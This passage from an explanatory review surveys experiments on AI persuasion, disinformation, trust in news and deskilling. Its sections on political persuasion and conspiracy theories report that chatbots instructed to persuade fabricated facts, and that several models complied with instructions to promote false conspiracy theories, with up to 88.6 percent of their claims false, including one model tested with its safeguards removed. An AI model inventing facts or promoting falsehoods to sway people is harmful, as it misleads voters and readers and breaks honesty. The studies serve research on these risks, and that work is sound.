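EU law relies on people to catch some AI errors. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Among other things, overseers must be able to stay aware of automation bias, understand the system's limits, and disregard or override its output. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the kind of system.

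The trials suggest that knowing about automation bias is not enough to prevent it. General warnings had little or no reliable effect, and even substantial training left people vulnerable. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those given ChatGPT suggestions with deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those given error-free suggestions. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the course may still have helped.

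Overseers also need a way to find out which outputs are wrong. Access to accurate sources was the most promising remedy in these trials. In earlier experiments, people did better when researchers paid them for accuracy, and usually did better when shown the correct answers. None of the trials tested official overseers, who may have more expertise and more at stake than online participants.

Letting overseers override an AI can also do harm if they can't tell when to do it. Participants in Mishra and colleagues' study overrode the AI's advice on 30.5% of the cars. The AI was wrong in 32% of those cases, compared with the 25% expected if participants had chosen which verdicts to override at random.

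## Experiments on whether AI-written falsehoods change beliefs

In the experiments described so far, people consulted an AI for help with a task. AI-written falsehoods can also reach people who never asked for them, for example in a social media post or in a chat with a bot that a campaign set up to win votes. Researchers have tested whether people can tell AI text from human text, whether they believe it, and whether a conversation with an AI changes their beliefs. The answers can differ, because someone who can't tell that a machine wrote a post may still see that it is false.

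### Truth discernment

Suppose people believe 70% of true headlines and 40% of false ones. Their truth discernment, the gap between the two, is 30 percentage points. After a campaign against fake news, they believe 60% of the true headlines and 30% of the false ones. They believe fewer falsehoods, but their discernment is still 30 points because they have become equally sceptical of true and false headlines. If they still believed 70% of the true headlines, their discernment would be 40 points.

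When most items are true, the extra doubt falls mostly on true items, as it does with warnings that make people warier of all AI advice. The campaign would still look successful in a study that measured only belief in false headlines.

*Spotting false news and doubting true news*, a meta-analysis that measured discernment and scepticism separately, found that people were more inclined to doubt true news than to believe false news. This scepticism was greater in studies that showed headlines with pictures than in studies that showed headlines alone, but discernment did not differ detectably.

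### Reading AI-written text

Early experiments used GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. In *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023) showed 697 people true and false tweets written by GPT-3 or by real users. Participants could not tell GPT-3's tweets from human ones, and they recognised false tweets slightly less often when GPT-3 had written them. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* reports recognition scores of 0.89 for GPT-3's false tweets and 0.92 for human ones. But GPT-3's accurate tweets were easier to understand than human ones.

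*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) compared articles written by GPT-3 with real articles by foreign propagandists. The GPT-3 articles were highly persuasive, and under some conditions they were as persuasive as the real ones when a person had improved the prompt or selected the best outputs.

A much larger experiment suggests that whether AI or a person wrote a headline makes little difference to whether people believe it. Stefkovics and Gere (2026), in *Beliefs and sharing intentions of human- and AI-generated fake news*, showed eight headlines about the war in Ukraine to 27,000 people in 27 European countries. AI wrote four and people wrote four, and half of each set were fake. Participants did not know the source. They rated 57% of the real headlines and 34% of the fake ones as mostly or completely real, so their discernment (the gap between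 the two) was 23 percentage points. They gave that rating to 47% of the AI-written headlines and 44% of the human-written ones.

AI-written headlines scored slightly higher than human-written ones, whether they were true or false. In countries that do not border Russia or Ukraine, real headlines averaged 2.64 out of 4 when AI wrote them and 2.57 when people did. Fake headlines averaged 2.19 and 2.14, respectively. Discernment, the difference between the real and fake scores, was therefore nearly the same for AI headlines (0.45) and human ones (0.43). Willingness to share was also similar, at 31% for AI-written headlines and 29% for human-written ones.

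The evidence is mixed on whether labelling text as AI-written protects readers from being misled. Stefkovics and Gere cite two earlier studies in which labelling a headline as AI-generated made people believe it less even when it was true, another case of general scepticism. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* found that the label did not make policy arguments less persuasive. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, tested AI-written messages on 4,829 people and found that the messages shifted attitudes on subjects as divisive as an assault weapons ban.

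If people believe AI-written falsehoods about as readily as human ones, the main danger of AI text is that it is cheap to produce. *Generative propaganda* found that a state-backed website published more articles, on a wider range of subjects, after it adopted AI tools. A later section covers how much of this material people see.

### Talking to an AI about politics

Unlike an article, a chatbot can also answer objections. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of this, with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference between these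 participants' final ratings and those of a control group that had no such conversation.

Hackenburg and colleagues report that reading a 200-word message by GPT-4o shifted opinions by 6.1 points, and talking to it shifted them by about 9. For GPT-4.5, a larger model, the shifts were 6.9 and about 10.5 points. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained.

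However, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that neither interaction nor tailoring a message to the reader was clearly more persuasive than a generic message. Hackenburg and colleagues had far more participants, so they could detect smaller differences, but they also found that tailoring added less than half a point on average. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI was also more persuasive than skilled human persuaders, so its advantage is not limited to comparisons with amateurs.

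In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, December 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned people to chat with an AI that supported one of the two main candidates in a national election. About two months before the 2024 US election, a pro-Harris AI moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, according to Waldron (2026) in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*. This was roughly four times the effect of traditional advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. Waldron reports that a pro-Trump AI moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump, but Czarnek gave the figure as 2.3 in Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*.

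The US experiment had 2,306 participants. Similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their 2025 elections found much larger shifts among opposition voters, of about 10 points. Americans may have shifted less because they had already heard a great deal about both candidates. Vargiu and Nai (2025) note in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on both papers, that about a third of the US effect remained a month later.

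A shift of 3.9 points does not mean that 3.9% of voters changed sides, because someone who moves from 20 to 24 on a scale where 100 is full support for Harris still prefers Trump. The Canadian results include a more direct measure of switching. Lin's policy brief *Governing AI Persuasion* reports that 1 in 11 voters who chatted with an AI supporting Mark Carney switched to him, and 1 in 13 switched to Pierre Poilievre after chatting with an AI that supported him. The brief at one point calls this switching votes, but the experiment recorded only how people said they would vote.

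### Why persuasive models made more false claims

These experiments measured opinions about subjects such as a candidate or a tax, which are not true or false in the way a headline is. The experiments bear on misinformation mainly because the researchers also checked the accuracy of what the models told people. Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI that could search the web to rate 466,769 claims, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. About 81% of the claims were more accurate than not.

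The most effective of eight persuasion strategies was to give people a lot of facts and evidence. It shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as possible. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, forbidding the AI to use facts cut its effect by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland.

But models that made more claims tended to get a larger share of them wrong. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o followed the facts-and-evidence strategy, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% were accurate. With other strategies it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. David Rand, a senior author of both papers, suspects that a model told to supply more facts runs out of true ones and starts making things up.

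The way developers train a model also affects both persuasion and accuracy. The table shows three examples from Hackenburg and colleagues.

| Change to the model | Change in persuasion (points) | Change in share of accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Open models: a second model picks the most persuasive of several replies | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Open models: training on earlier persuasive conversations | +0.3 (could be chance) | +4.9 |
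| GPT-4o: OpenAI's version of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |

Combining the most persuasive settings would shift opinions by an estimated 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among people who disagreed at the start. Under these settings, the AI made 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% (about 6.6) were inaccurate. Across all settings, it averaged 5.6 claims per conversation, of which 16% (about 0.9) were inaccurate.

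This does not show that the falsehoods persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but became no more persuasive. Across all the conditions, the number of false claims did not predict persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," Rand told Science News, in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Among open models with the same training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate, so greater persuasiveness does not have to mean lower accuracy.

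Lin and colleagues also found that, in all three countries, AIs supporting the right-leaning candidate made more inaccurate claims, even though the researchers had told every AI to stick to facts.

### Correcting false beliefs and spreading them

The same ability can make people's beliefs more accurate. In 2024, Costello and two colleagues reported that conversations with an AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. Waldron describes a later experiment by some of the same researchers in which the AI's arguments worked even when people thought they were talking to a human expert. The arguments therefore seem to have persuaded people, rather than faith in machines. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) applies the approach to new theories as they develop.

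The method can also increase belief in conspiracy theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An AI was then randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory. A fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

The table shows the average change in belief on a 100-point scale, and how many of the AI's claims were false when it was told to promote the theory. The instructions allowed the AI to lie in every row except the third.

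| Model | Change when told to argue for the theory | Change when told to argue against it | False claims when told to argue for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
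| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | – | 3.6% |

With standard GPT-4o, arguments against the theory were no more persuasive on average than arguments for it. OpenAI's safeguards made no detectable difference, since the model tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations with or without them. However, very large changes were more common toward the truth. In the first study, 16% of people who heard arguments against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it.

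Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments made it about two thirds less effective at misleading people and almost as effective as before at correcting them. It failed to promote the theory in 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to, often arguing against the theory once it began to present the facts. GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote it, even without an instruction to be accurate, and people came away believing the theory less. A developer can therefore build a model that resists this use, though the other three companies' models mostly complied.

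Accuracy is only a partial safeguard, because a model can mislead people by choosing true but suggestive facts and leaving out the context. A fact-checker who examined each sentence separately would find little to object to. In the most accurate quarter of standard GPT-4o's conversations, arguments for the theory still raised belief by 11.5 points.

Correcting the false beliefs worked well. After the first study, a second AI conversation told misled participants what had happened and rebutted each false claim. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. Few real corrections happen under such favourable conditions, since this one came immediately and addressed exactly what each person had heard. Because the correction was immediate, the study could not measure how long the false beliefs would have lasted without it.

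Arguments against a false theory changed what people were willing to post more than arguments for it did. Participants in the fourth study wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. Arguments against the theory reduced the share of people who would post in its favour by 23.9 percentage points. Arguments for it raised that share by 8.8 points with Claude and 8.5 with Grok, and either increase could be due to chance. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public because sharing falsehoods can damage their reputation. If so, counting false posts would underestimate how many people had privately come to believe a theory.

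People who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more readily in either direction, while frequent AI users changed theirs less readily. Political views made no reliable difference.

### Chatbots as fact-checkers

DeVerna and colleagues tested AI fact-checks shown with headlines, rather than corrections made in a long conversation with one person, in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023). They showed Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true, and gave some participants fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5. On average, these did not change participants' discernment between true and false headlines, while fact-checks by people improved it.

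The AI's mistakes probably explain the difference. It correctly identified 90% of the false headlines but only 15% of the true ones, according to *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reanalysed the data. It called 20% of the true headlines false and was unsure about the other 65%.

These error rates would do more damage outside the experiment, where most headlines are true. Given 950 true headlines and 50 false ones, the AI would label 190 of the true ones and 45 of the false ones as false, so about four in five of its "false" labels would be wrong.

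ChatGPT 3.5 is obsolete, and newer work gives a better picture. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models* (2026) found that, among both liberals and conservatives, correct AI fact-checks raised trust in true headlines and lowered it in false ones, which improves discernment. But people also follow some incorrect fact-checks. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, participants used 36% of an AI's wrong verdicts. The overall benefit therefore depends on how often the AI errs on the headlines people ask about, which may be recent and disputed.

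How much an AI changes people's beliefs also depends on whether they regard it as fair. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to talk people out of economic misconceptions in three rounds of conversation. It was less persuasive when people perceived it as politically biased. Accusing an accurate AI fact-checker of bias could therefore make it less persuasive.

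### From the experiment to ordinary life

Participants in these experiments had agreed to take part and were shown the message. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants received a fixed fee and had to complete at least two turns of conversation, though most went on for longer. Outside a survey, people can ignore a political chatbot or close the window. If a campaign got 2% of its opponents' voters to have such a conversation and 1 in 11 of those who did switched, as in the pro-Carney experiment, it would gain about 0.18% of its opponents' voters, or 0.06% if only a third of the effect lasted. That could still decide a very close election, but it is far smaller than the headline figures.

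In a real campaign, people would also hear from the other side, which could cancel some of the effect. But participants in Lin and colleagues' study knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) points out. People might resist less if they didn't know this. The experiments also show what a model can do when instructed to persuade, and a chatbot may behave differently when someone asks it an ordinary question about politics.

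Nearly all the results are also self-reported. A person who moves a slider from 55 to 68 may have changed their mind, or may only be acknowledging a good argument they will forget. Costello and colleagues cite evidence that participants in online experiments rarely give answers just to please the researchers, and that stated willingness to share is a fair guide to real sharing. The effects that remained after a month suggest some of the change was real. But these studies did not observe whether anyone voted differently or acted on a false belief.

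## Experiments on trust in news, officials and evidence

Trust in news and politicians changes for many reasons, so a survey that records a decline cannot show how much of it is due to AI. An experiment can isolate AI's effect by randomly assigning what participants see. Researchers might show some participants a deepfake and others a genuine video. They can also test the effect of reading a warning about deepfakes, a politician's claim that real evidence is fake, or a label saying that AI wrote a text. If trust then differs between the groups by more than chance would explain, the difference in what they saw caused it.

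### Claims that real evidence is fake

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) ran the first experiments on the liar's dividend, reported in *The Liar's Dividend*. Between February 2021 and November 2022, they ran five surveys with 15,287 American adults. Each participant saw a report of a real scandal over offensive remarks by a former politician. The four politicians, identified in the paper's supporting material, were the Democrats Jesse Jackson and John Murtha and the Republicans Tim James and Todd Akin.

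Some participants then read a response that the researchers had written for the politician. One version called the story false and stressed how hard it is to know what is true these days. Another blamed the story on political opponents. A control group saw no response. Participants then said whether they would support the politician, defend them, vote for them or give them money.

Two of the surveys showed the scandal either as text or as a short video. The table gives the gain in support, in standard deviations, compared with no response. Researchers in this field usually call 0.1 small and 0.2 medium.

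| Scandal shown as | Politician's false claim | February 2021 | November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Hard to know what is true | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Text | Opponents are to blame | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Video | Hard to know what is true | No clear gain | No clear gain |
| Video | Opponents are to blame | No clear gain | 0.14 |

Politicians therefore gained support by lying about a written report. In the 2021 survey, 44% of people who read about the scandal and saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32–34% of those who read a false claim. Under the Bayesian argument, gains should be largest among people already inclined to believe the denial. When the politician blamed opponents, the gain was 0.28 among members of the politician's own party, but still 0.17 among members of the other party.

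Lying about a video helped the politician in only one of four tests. That test took place just after the 2022 elections, when party loyalty may have been stronger. The share of people who had not heard of deepfakes had also fallen from 22% to 8% between the two surveys. The wording may explain part of the difference between text and video. The politician simply denied the written story but called the video a deepfake, which implies that somebody made the effort to fake it.

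These results do not show that the spread of fakes created the dividend. In a separate survey of 2,996 people, Schiff and colleagues compared three responses to a scandal described in text: a claim of misinformation, a plain denial and an apology. The claim of misinformation produced 0.10 standard deviations more support than the apology, but only 0.06 more than the plain denial, a difference that could be due to chance. Politicians were denying scandals long before deepfakes existed. To isolate AI's contribution, an experiment would also have to vary how common people think fakes are.

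It is also unclear whether the lie worked by changing what people believed. Three of the surveys found no effect on belief in the scandal. The last survey asked more precisely whether the politician "really said" the words, and in that survey the lie lowered belief from 44% to about 35%. Some voters may simply reward a politician for fighting back. In the one survey that tested it, a short fact-check confirming the original story removed the politician's gain in support, but that gain was already small.

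#### A later test with video

Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, suspected that video is no longer such strong protection against false denials. In early 2024 they showed 182 people in Germany, mostly students, a genuine clip of an American state politician, supposedly drunk, slurring through a speech. Participants then read either an apology or a false claim that the clip was a deepfake.

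People who read the lie rated the two politicians' leadership ability higher than people who read an apology did, at 4.39 and 4.07 compared with 2.97 and 3.01 on a scale from 1 to 7. They were also more inclined to think that the clip had been manipulated, although their average answers stayed fairly close to "undecided".

This result differs from the earlier one partly because the studies made different comparisons. An apology confirms the misconduct, so some of the gap may be a penalty for confessing. The study had no group in which the politician stayed silent, which was the comparison Schiff and colleagues used for video. The researchers' analysis suggests that doubt about the clip explains only about a sixth of the gap (0.20 of 1.22 points). The lie may also have been easier to believe because the politicians were unfamiliar, whereas half of the videos in the American surveys were somewhat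 familiar to the people who watched them.

Outside experiments, a politician's reputation can lead people to reject the claim that real footage is fake. In July 2023 the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol said that damaging but authentic footage was AI-generated, arguing that anyone's voice is now easy to imitate. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) found that only 1.9% of the public reactions it analysed accepted this claim, and many cited Ardol's record as a reason for disbelief. People who react in public are not a representative sample of voters, but the survey experiments mostly left out this kind of distrust because they used politicians who were retired or unknown to participants.

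### Deepfakes, doubt and warnings

In an early experiment, Vaccari and Chadwick (2020) showed people a deepfake of Barack Obama and found that it left viewers uncertain more often than it deceived them. Those who were uncertain reported less trust in news on social media.

The second step in that finding is weaker than the first because researchers can randomly assign people to watch a fake, but not to feel unsure. People who already distrust the news may be quicker to doubt a video. Grohmann and colleagues also found that participants who thought the genuine clip was manipulated trusted the media less (a correlation of −0.20), but those who had read the deepfake claim trusted the media about as much as those who had read the apology.

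A fake can also do damage without anyone believing it. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are* describes an experiment in two countries in which deepfakes lowered people's opinion of the politician shown. Americans who saw a fake video of Nancy Pelosi twice thought worse of her than those who saw it once, but they did not find its claims more believable. Most of the harm had faded by the end of the week. *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* reports three experiments, with 673 people in all, in which fake videos, such as one of a person confessing to a crime, still influenced viewers who had been told the videos were fake.

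Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), cited by Schiff and colleagues, found that people who had read a general warning about deepfakes were more likely to think genuine videos were fake. Grohmann and colleagues point to similar research on written news, in which warnings about misinformation made accurate reports seem less credible. In both cases, the warnings made people more sceptical in general rather than better at telling true from false, which is the side effect that Chesney and Citron feared.

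### The Süddeutsche Zeitung experiment

If fakes make people doubt everything, they should hurt careful newspapers as well as careless ones. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2025) tested this with readers of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a large and respected German daily. Unlike most experiments on trust, it recorded what people did afterwards as well as what they said.

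In February and March 2025, 17,199 people, nearly all of them subscribers, took a short picture quiz at the newspaper's invitation, which was also open to other website visitors. Half saw three pairs of pictures and were asked which were made with AI. The other half saw similar pictures, all real, and were asked in which countries they were taken. The AI quiz was meant to be humbling, and people got 28% of its questions right, compared with 88% in the geography quiz.

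The AI quiz raised concern about misinformation by 0.3 standard deviations and lowered average trust in news outlets and social platforms by about 0.1. Trust in the *Süddeutsche* itself fell by only 0.02 points, from an average of 2.9 on a scale with a maximum of 3. Trust in Instagram and the tabloid *Bild* fell by about 0.05 points.

Yet the same readers used the newspaper more. Campante and colleagues could link about 6,000 participants to their browsing records. In the three days after the quiz, those who had taken the AI version made 2.5% more daily visits than the others, or about one extra visit a day for every nine readers. The increase came from heavy readers. It then shrank, and by the second week after the quiz it was no longer distinguishable from chance.

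The effect on subscriptions lasted longer. The gap in retention between the two groups grew from 0.4 percentage points after two months, which could be chance, to about 1.1 points after five. That is small in absolute terms because few people cancelled, but it means about a third fewer subscribers left. Campante and colleagues (2026) estimate that this was worth €456,000 a year to the newspaper. The quiz did not change how much readers said they would pay for news, so asking them would not have revealed the effect.

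#### Why trust and use moved in opposite directions

Campante and colleagues explain the result with a simple model. Careful sources become more valuable as fakes spread, as in the earlier example of a broadcaster that checks its videos, but here they also become somewhat less accurate. Suppose a newspaper's reports are wrong 2% of the time and posts in a social media feed are wrong 10% of the time, and these rates rise to 3% and 30% as fakes spread. A sensible reader trusts both less, but has more reason to use the newspaper because its advantage has grown from 8 percentage points to 27.

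Every source in the experiment lost some trust, but a source can lose trust and gain readers at the same time, so the claim that fakes make all sources lose is too simple. In the model, the newspaper's gain depends on checking, which limits the damage fakes do to it. If fakes damaged the newspaper as much as other sources, demand for it would fall.

The researchers ruled out some other explanations. A hard quiz might engage readers more than an easy one, but people who found the geography quiz hard behaved no differently from those who found it easy. Retention was also higher among people who took the AI quiz than among similar subscribers who took neither quiz. Readers may also have rewarded the *Süddeutsche*, which ran the quiz itself, for teaching them something useful, and this is harder to rule out. Readers warned by a government or a rival might not have turned to the *Süddeutsche*.

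The result also comes from people who already trusted the newspaper almost as much as the scale allowed. It cannot show what happens to people who trust no newspaper, whom widespread fakes might harm most. The experiment also does not show that less careful sources lost readers, because the researchers did not report visits to other sites.

A much larger trial should help with some of this. *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (2025), registered by the same researchers, randomly divided about 150,000 of the newspaper's subscribers into three groups. One group was emailed an article and quiz on spotting deepfake videos, another was emailed an ordinary article, and the third received no email. The registry does not yet list results.

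### Admitting to the use of AI

People who disclose that they used AI to write something often lose some of their readers' trust, even though disclosure is meant to protect it. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins, in *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox* (2026), asked 547 people to read a work email or social media post by someone called JT in favour of remote work. They then told each reader that JT had written it alone, had used an AI tool to refine it, or had used AI to write all of it. The table shows how trustworthy readers found JT, on a scale from 1 to 7.

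| What readers learned about the text | Social media post | Work email |
|---|---|---|
| JT wrote it without AI | 5.59 | 5.53 |
| JT used AI to help | 4.80 | 5.38 |
| AI wrote it without JT's oversight | 4.15 | 4.11 |

Readers trusted JT much less in both settings when JT handed over the whole task. Getting help also lowered trust in JT for the post, but the small drop for the email could be due to chance. Readers may see polishing a work email as routine but expect a personal post to be the writer's own work.

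The same participants rated the importance of disclosing AI use at 5.40 out of 7. They also said that a disclosure would not make them see a text more negatively, but in the experiment it often did, so people seem to underestimate their own reaction. Sahebi and colleagues call this combination a paradox, because it gives writers a reason to hide their AI use even though readers want it disclosed.

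The penalty for disclosing AI use may be smaller than the experiment found, because the comparison group read a text with an explicit assurance that no AI was involved, rather than one with no disclosure. An author who had used AI could give that assurance only by lying. Authors more often choose between disclosing and saying nothing, and readers who see no label may already suspect AI. The experiment also did not test how readers react when they find out that an author hid the use of AI.

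Some of the penalty is reasonable too. A message that AI wrote without JT's oversight is weaker evidence of what JT thinks, so it makes sense to find JT less sincere. It is less reasonable to distrust a factual report that an editor has checked, but newsrooms seem to face this distrust. An AI label can make people doubt even true headlines. Sahebi and colleagues cite Altay and Gilardi (2024), who found that this happens because readers assume that no human was involved. Sahebi and colleagues also cite Liu and colleagues (2023), who found that AI labels lowered trust in both factual news and opinion pieces.

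This suggests that a newsroom would lose less trust by stating what the AI did and who checked it than by using a bare label. The results for JT's email also support this, because readers penalised full automation much more than assistance. But a longer disclosure helps only if readers notice and believe it. As long as readers punish disclosure at all, honest newsrooms will be at a disadvantage unless the law makes others disclose too. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act partly does this by requiring that people can identify AI-generated content.

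### AI advice under an institution's name

Hospitals, airlines, universities and government agencies now offer chatbots on their own websites. Even if readers know from a disclosure that they are reading AI output, the institution's name may lead them to think that someone reliable is responsible for it. A patient might reasonably assume that the hospital has checked what its chatbot says, and so check its answers less than a general-purpose chatbot's.

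No experiment has properly tested this. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed the evidence in June 2026 in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* and found very few studies of such advisers in real use. They consider the effect of a branded interface understudied. Most of what is known comes from experiments with general chatbots or simulated advice, including several described in earlier sections.

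The review separates three responses to an answer that an institution's name could affect: scepticism (realising that the answer might be wrong), verification (checking it against another source) and reliance (letting it affect what one does). All 18 studies in the review's table examine reliance, but only two examine scepticism. If a hospital's logo made patients follow more wrong advice, a study that measured only reliance would not show whether they never doubted the advice or doubted it but did not check.

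People's trust in a source can change without changing how much the source influences them. In an experiment by Spearing and colleagues that the review describes, a warning about AI as a source lowered people's general trust in AI but did not significantly reduce the influence of specific AI-written falsehoods. Conversely, people might say they trust a chatbot more because it carries a hospital's name, yet follow its advice no more often. In Greubel and colleagues' investment experiment, learning that a bank ran the chatbot did not change its influence, which hints that the sender's identity may matter less than the argument.

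A fairly simple experiment could directly test whether an institution's name affects how people treat a chatbot's answers. Researchers could show everyone the same answers, some right and some wrong, but label them as coming from a hospital, an unknown company or no named source. They could then record who doubted, looked up or followed each answer. The hospital's name might raise acceptance of right and wrong answers equally, as explanations did in earlier experiments.

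Blanchard and colleagues add that institutions send mixed messages, for example by posting a disclaimer that a chatbot can make mistakes while advertising it as reliable. Courts and tribunals have tended to hold the organisation or professional responsible for the chatbot's errors despite such disclaimers.

### One exposure and years of trust

Nearly all these experiments measured trust within minutes of a single exposure. In four of their surveys, Schiff and colleagues found that a politician's false claim did not lower trust in the media compared with no response, but experiments of that size could easily miss a fall of 0.03 standard deviations. If 50 such claims over several years each lowered trust by that much and the effects never faded, trust would fall by 1.5 standard deviations, an enormous change. If each effect faded within a week, as most of the damage from the Pelosi deepfake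 did, trust would end up almost unchanged.

Grohmann and colleagues suggest that a politician who falsely calls every scandal a deepfake might eventually stop being believed. The timing in these experiments also favoured the liar, because the denial came right after the scandal, before journalists had time to confirm the story.

The *Süddeutsche Zeitung* experiment followed people for longer and found that the extra visits faded within weeks while the effect on subscriptions kept growing. A February 2026 survey of a different sample found no effect of the quiz on concern about misinformation or on trust in any outlet. A brief change in attitude may have been enough to stop some readers from cancelling.

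Trust in a newspaper or a court also rests on years of experience with it, including how it handles its mistakes, and a ten-minute survey cannot reproduce that experience. Researchers would need a comparison group that had never heard of deepfakes or false denials to measure the effect of years of them. By November 2022, only 8% of the Americans in one of these surveys could have belonged to such a group.

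## Studies of people who have worked and learned with AI over time

Someone who uses AI for months may become worse at doing the same work alone, or may get out of the habit of checking the AI's output. Researchers look for such changes by taking the AI away and testing people again, comparing people's unaided work before and after a workplace adopts AI, or analysing logs of real conversations.

Experiments give the clearest evidence about AI's effects when they randomly assign some people to work without AI, then take it away from the rest and compare the two groups. Most of these experiments are short. Before-and-after comparisons cover months of real work, but other things also change during that time, which makes the effect of AI harder to isolate. Usage logs record how people use AI but rarely what they can do without it.

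Also, most of the experiments involve students or programmers learning something new. A poor result may mean that they failed to learn a skill, but it does not show that experts would lose one they already have.

### Colonoscopies without AI

The best-known evidence that experts lose skill after they start using AI comes from Poland. In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor looks. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined only colonoscopies done without AI at four centres, in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after, when the doctors were using it for other patients.

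According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterward. The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients.

The study had no comparison group of doctors who never received the AI, so something else may have caused the fall. The season changed, and the mix of patients may have changed. If doctors tended to use the AI on patients who were more likely to have adenomas, the patients examined without it would have had fewer to find. The fall persisted after a statistical adjustment, but the researchers could adjust only for what they had recorded.

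*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises the published objections. Patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection, and the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. Neither the number of adenomas per colonoscopy nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, which the paper describes as hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This last objection is weaker than it sounds, because advanced growths are rarer and a study of this size could easily miss a fall in their detection.

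A Norwegian trial found no significant loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI in colonoscopies. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers removed it. They measured how often a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. For experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3%. Neither group's final rate differed significantly from its first.

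The two studies can both be right. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI by the final phase, while the Polish doctors still had it for other patients, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. The inexperienced doctors' final phase came well over a year after their first, and ordinary practice in between could have hidden a loss. The trial also does not rule out a modest decline, since the 95% interval for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%.

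### Learning mathematics with a chatbot

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, it took place in about fifty classrooms at a Turkish school in autumn 2023, over four 90-minute sessions. Some students practised with a chatbot based on GPT-4 that would give them answers, some with a tutor version that gave hints but not the answer, and some without AI.

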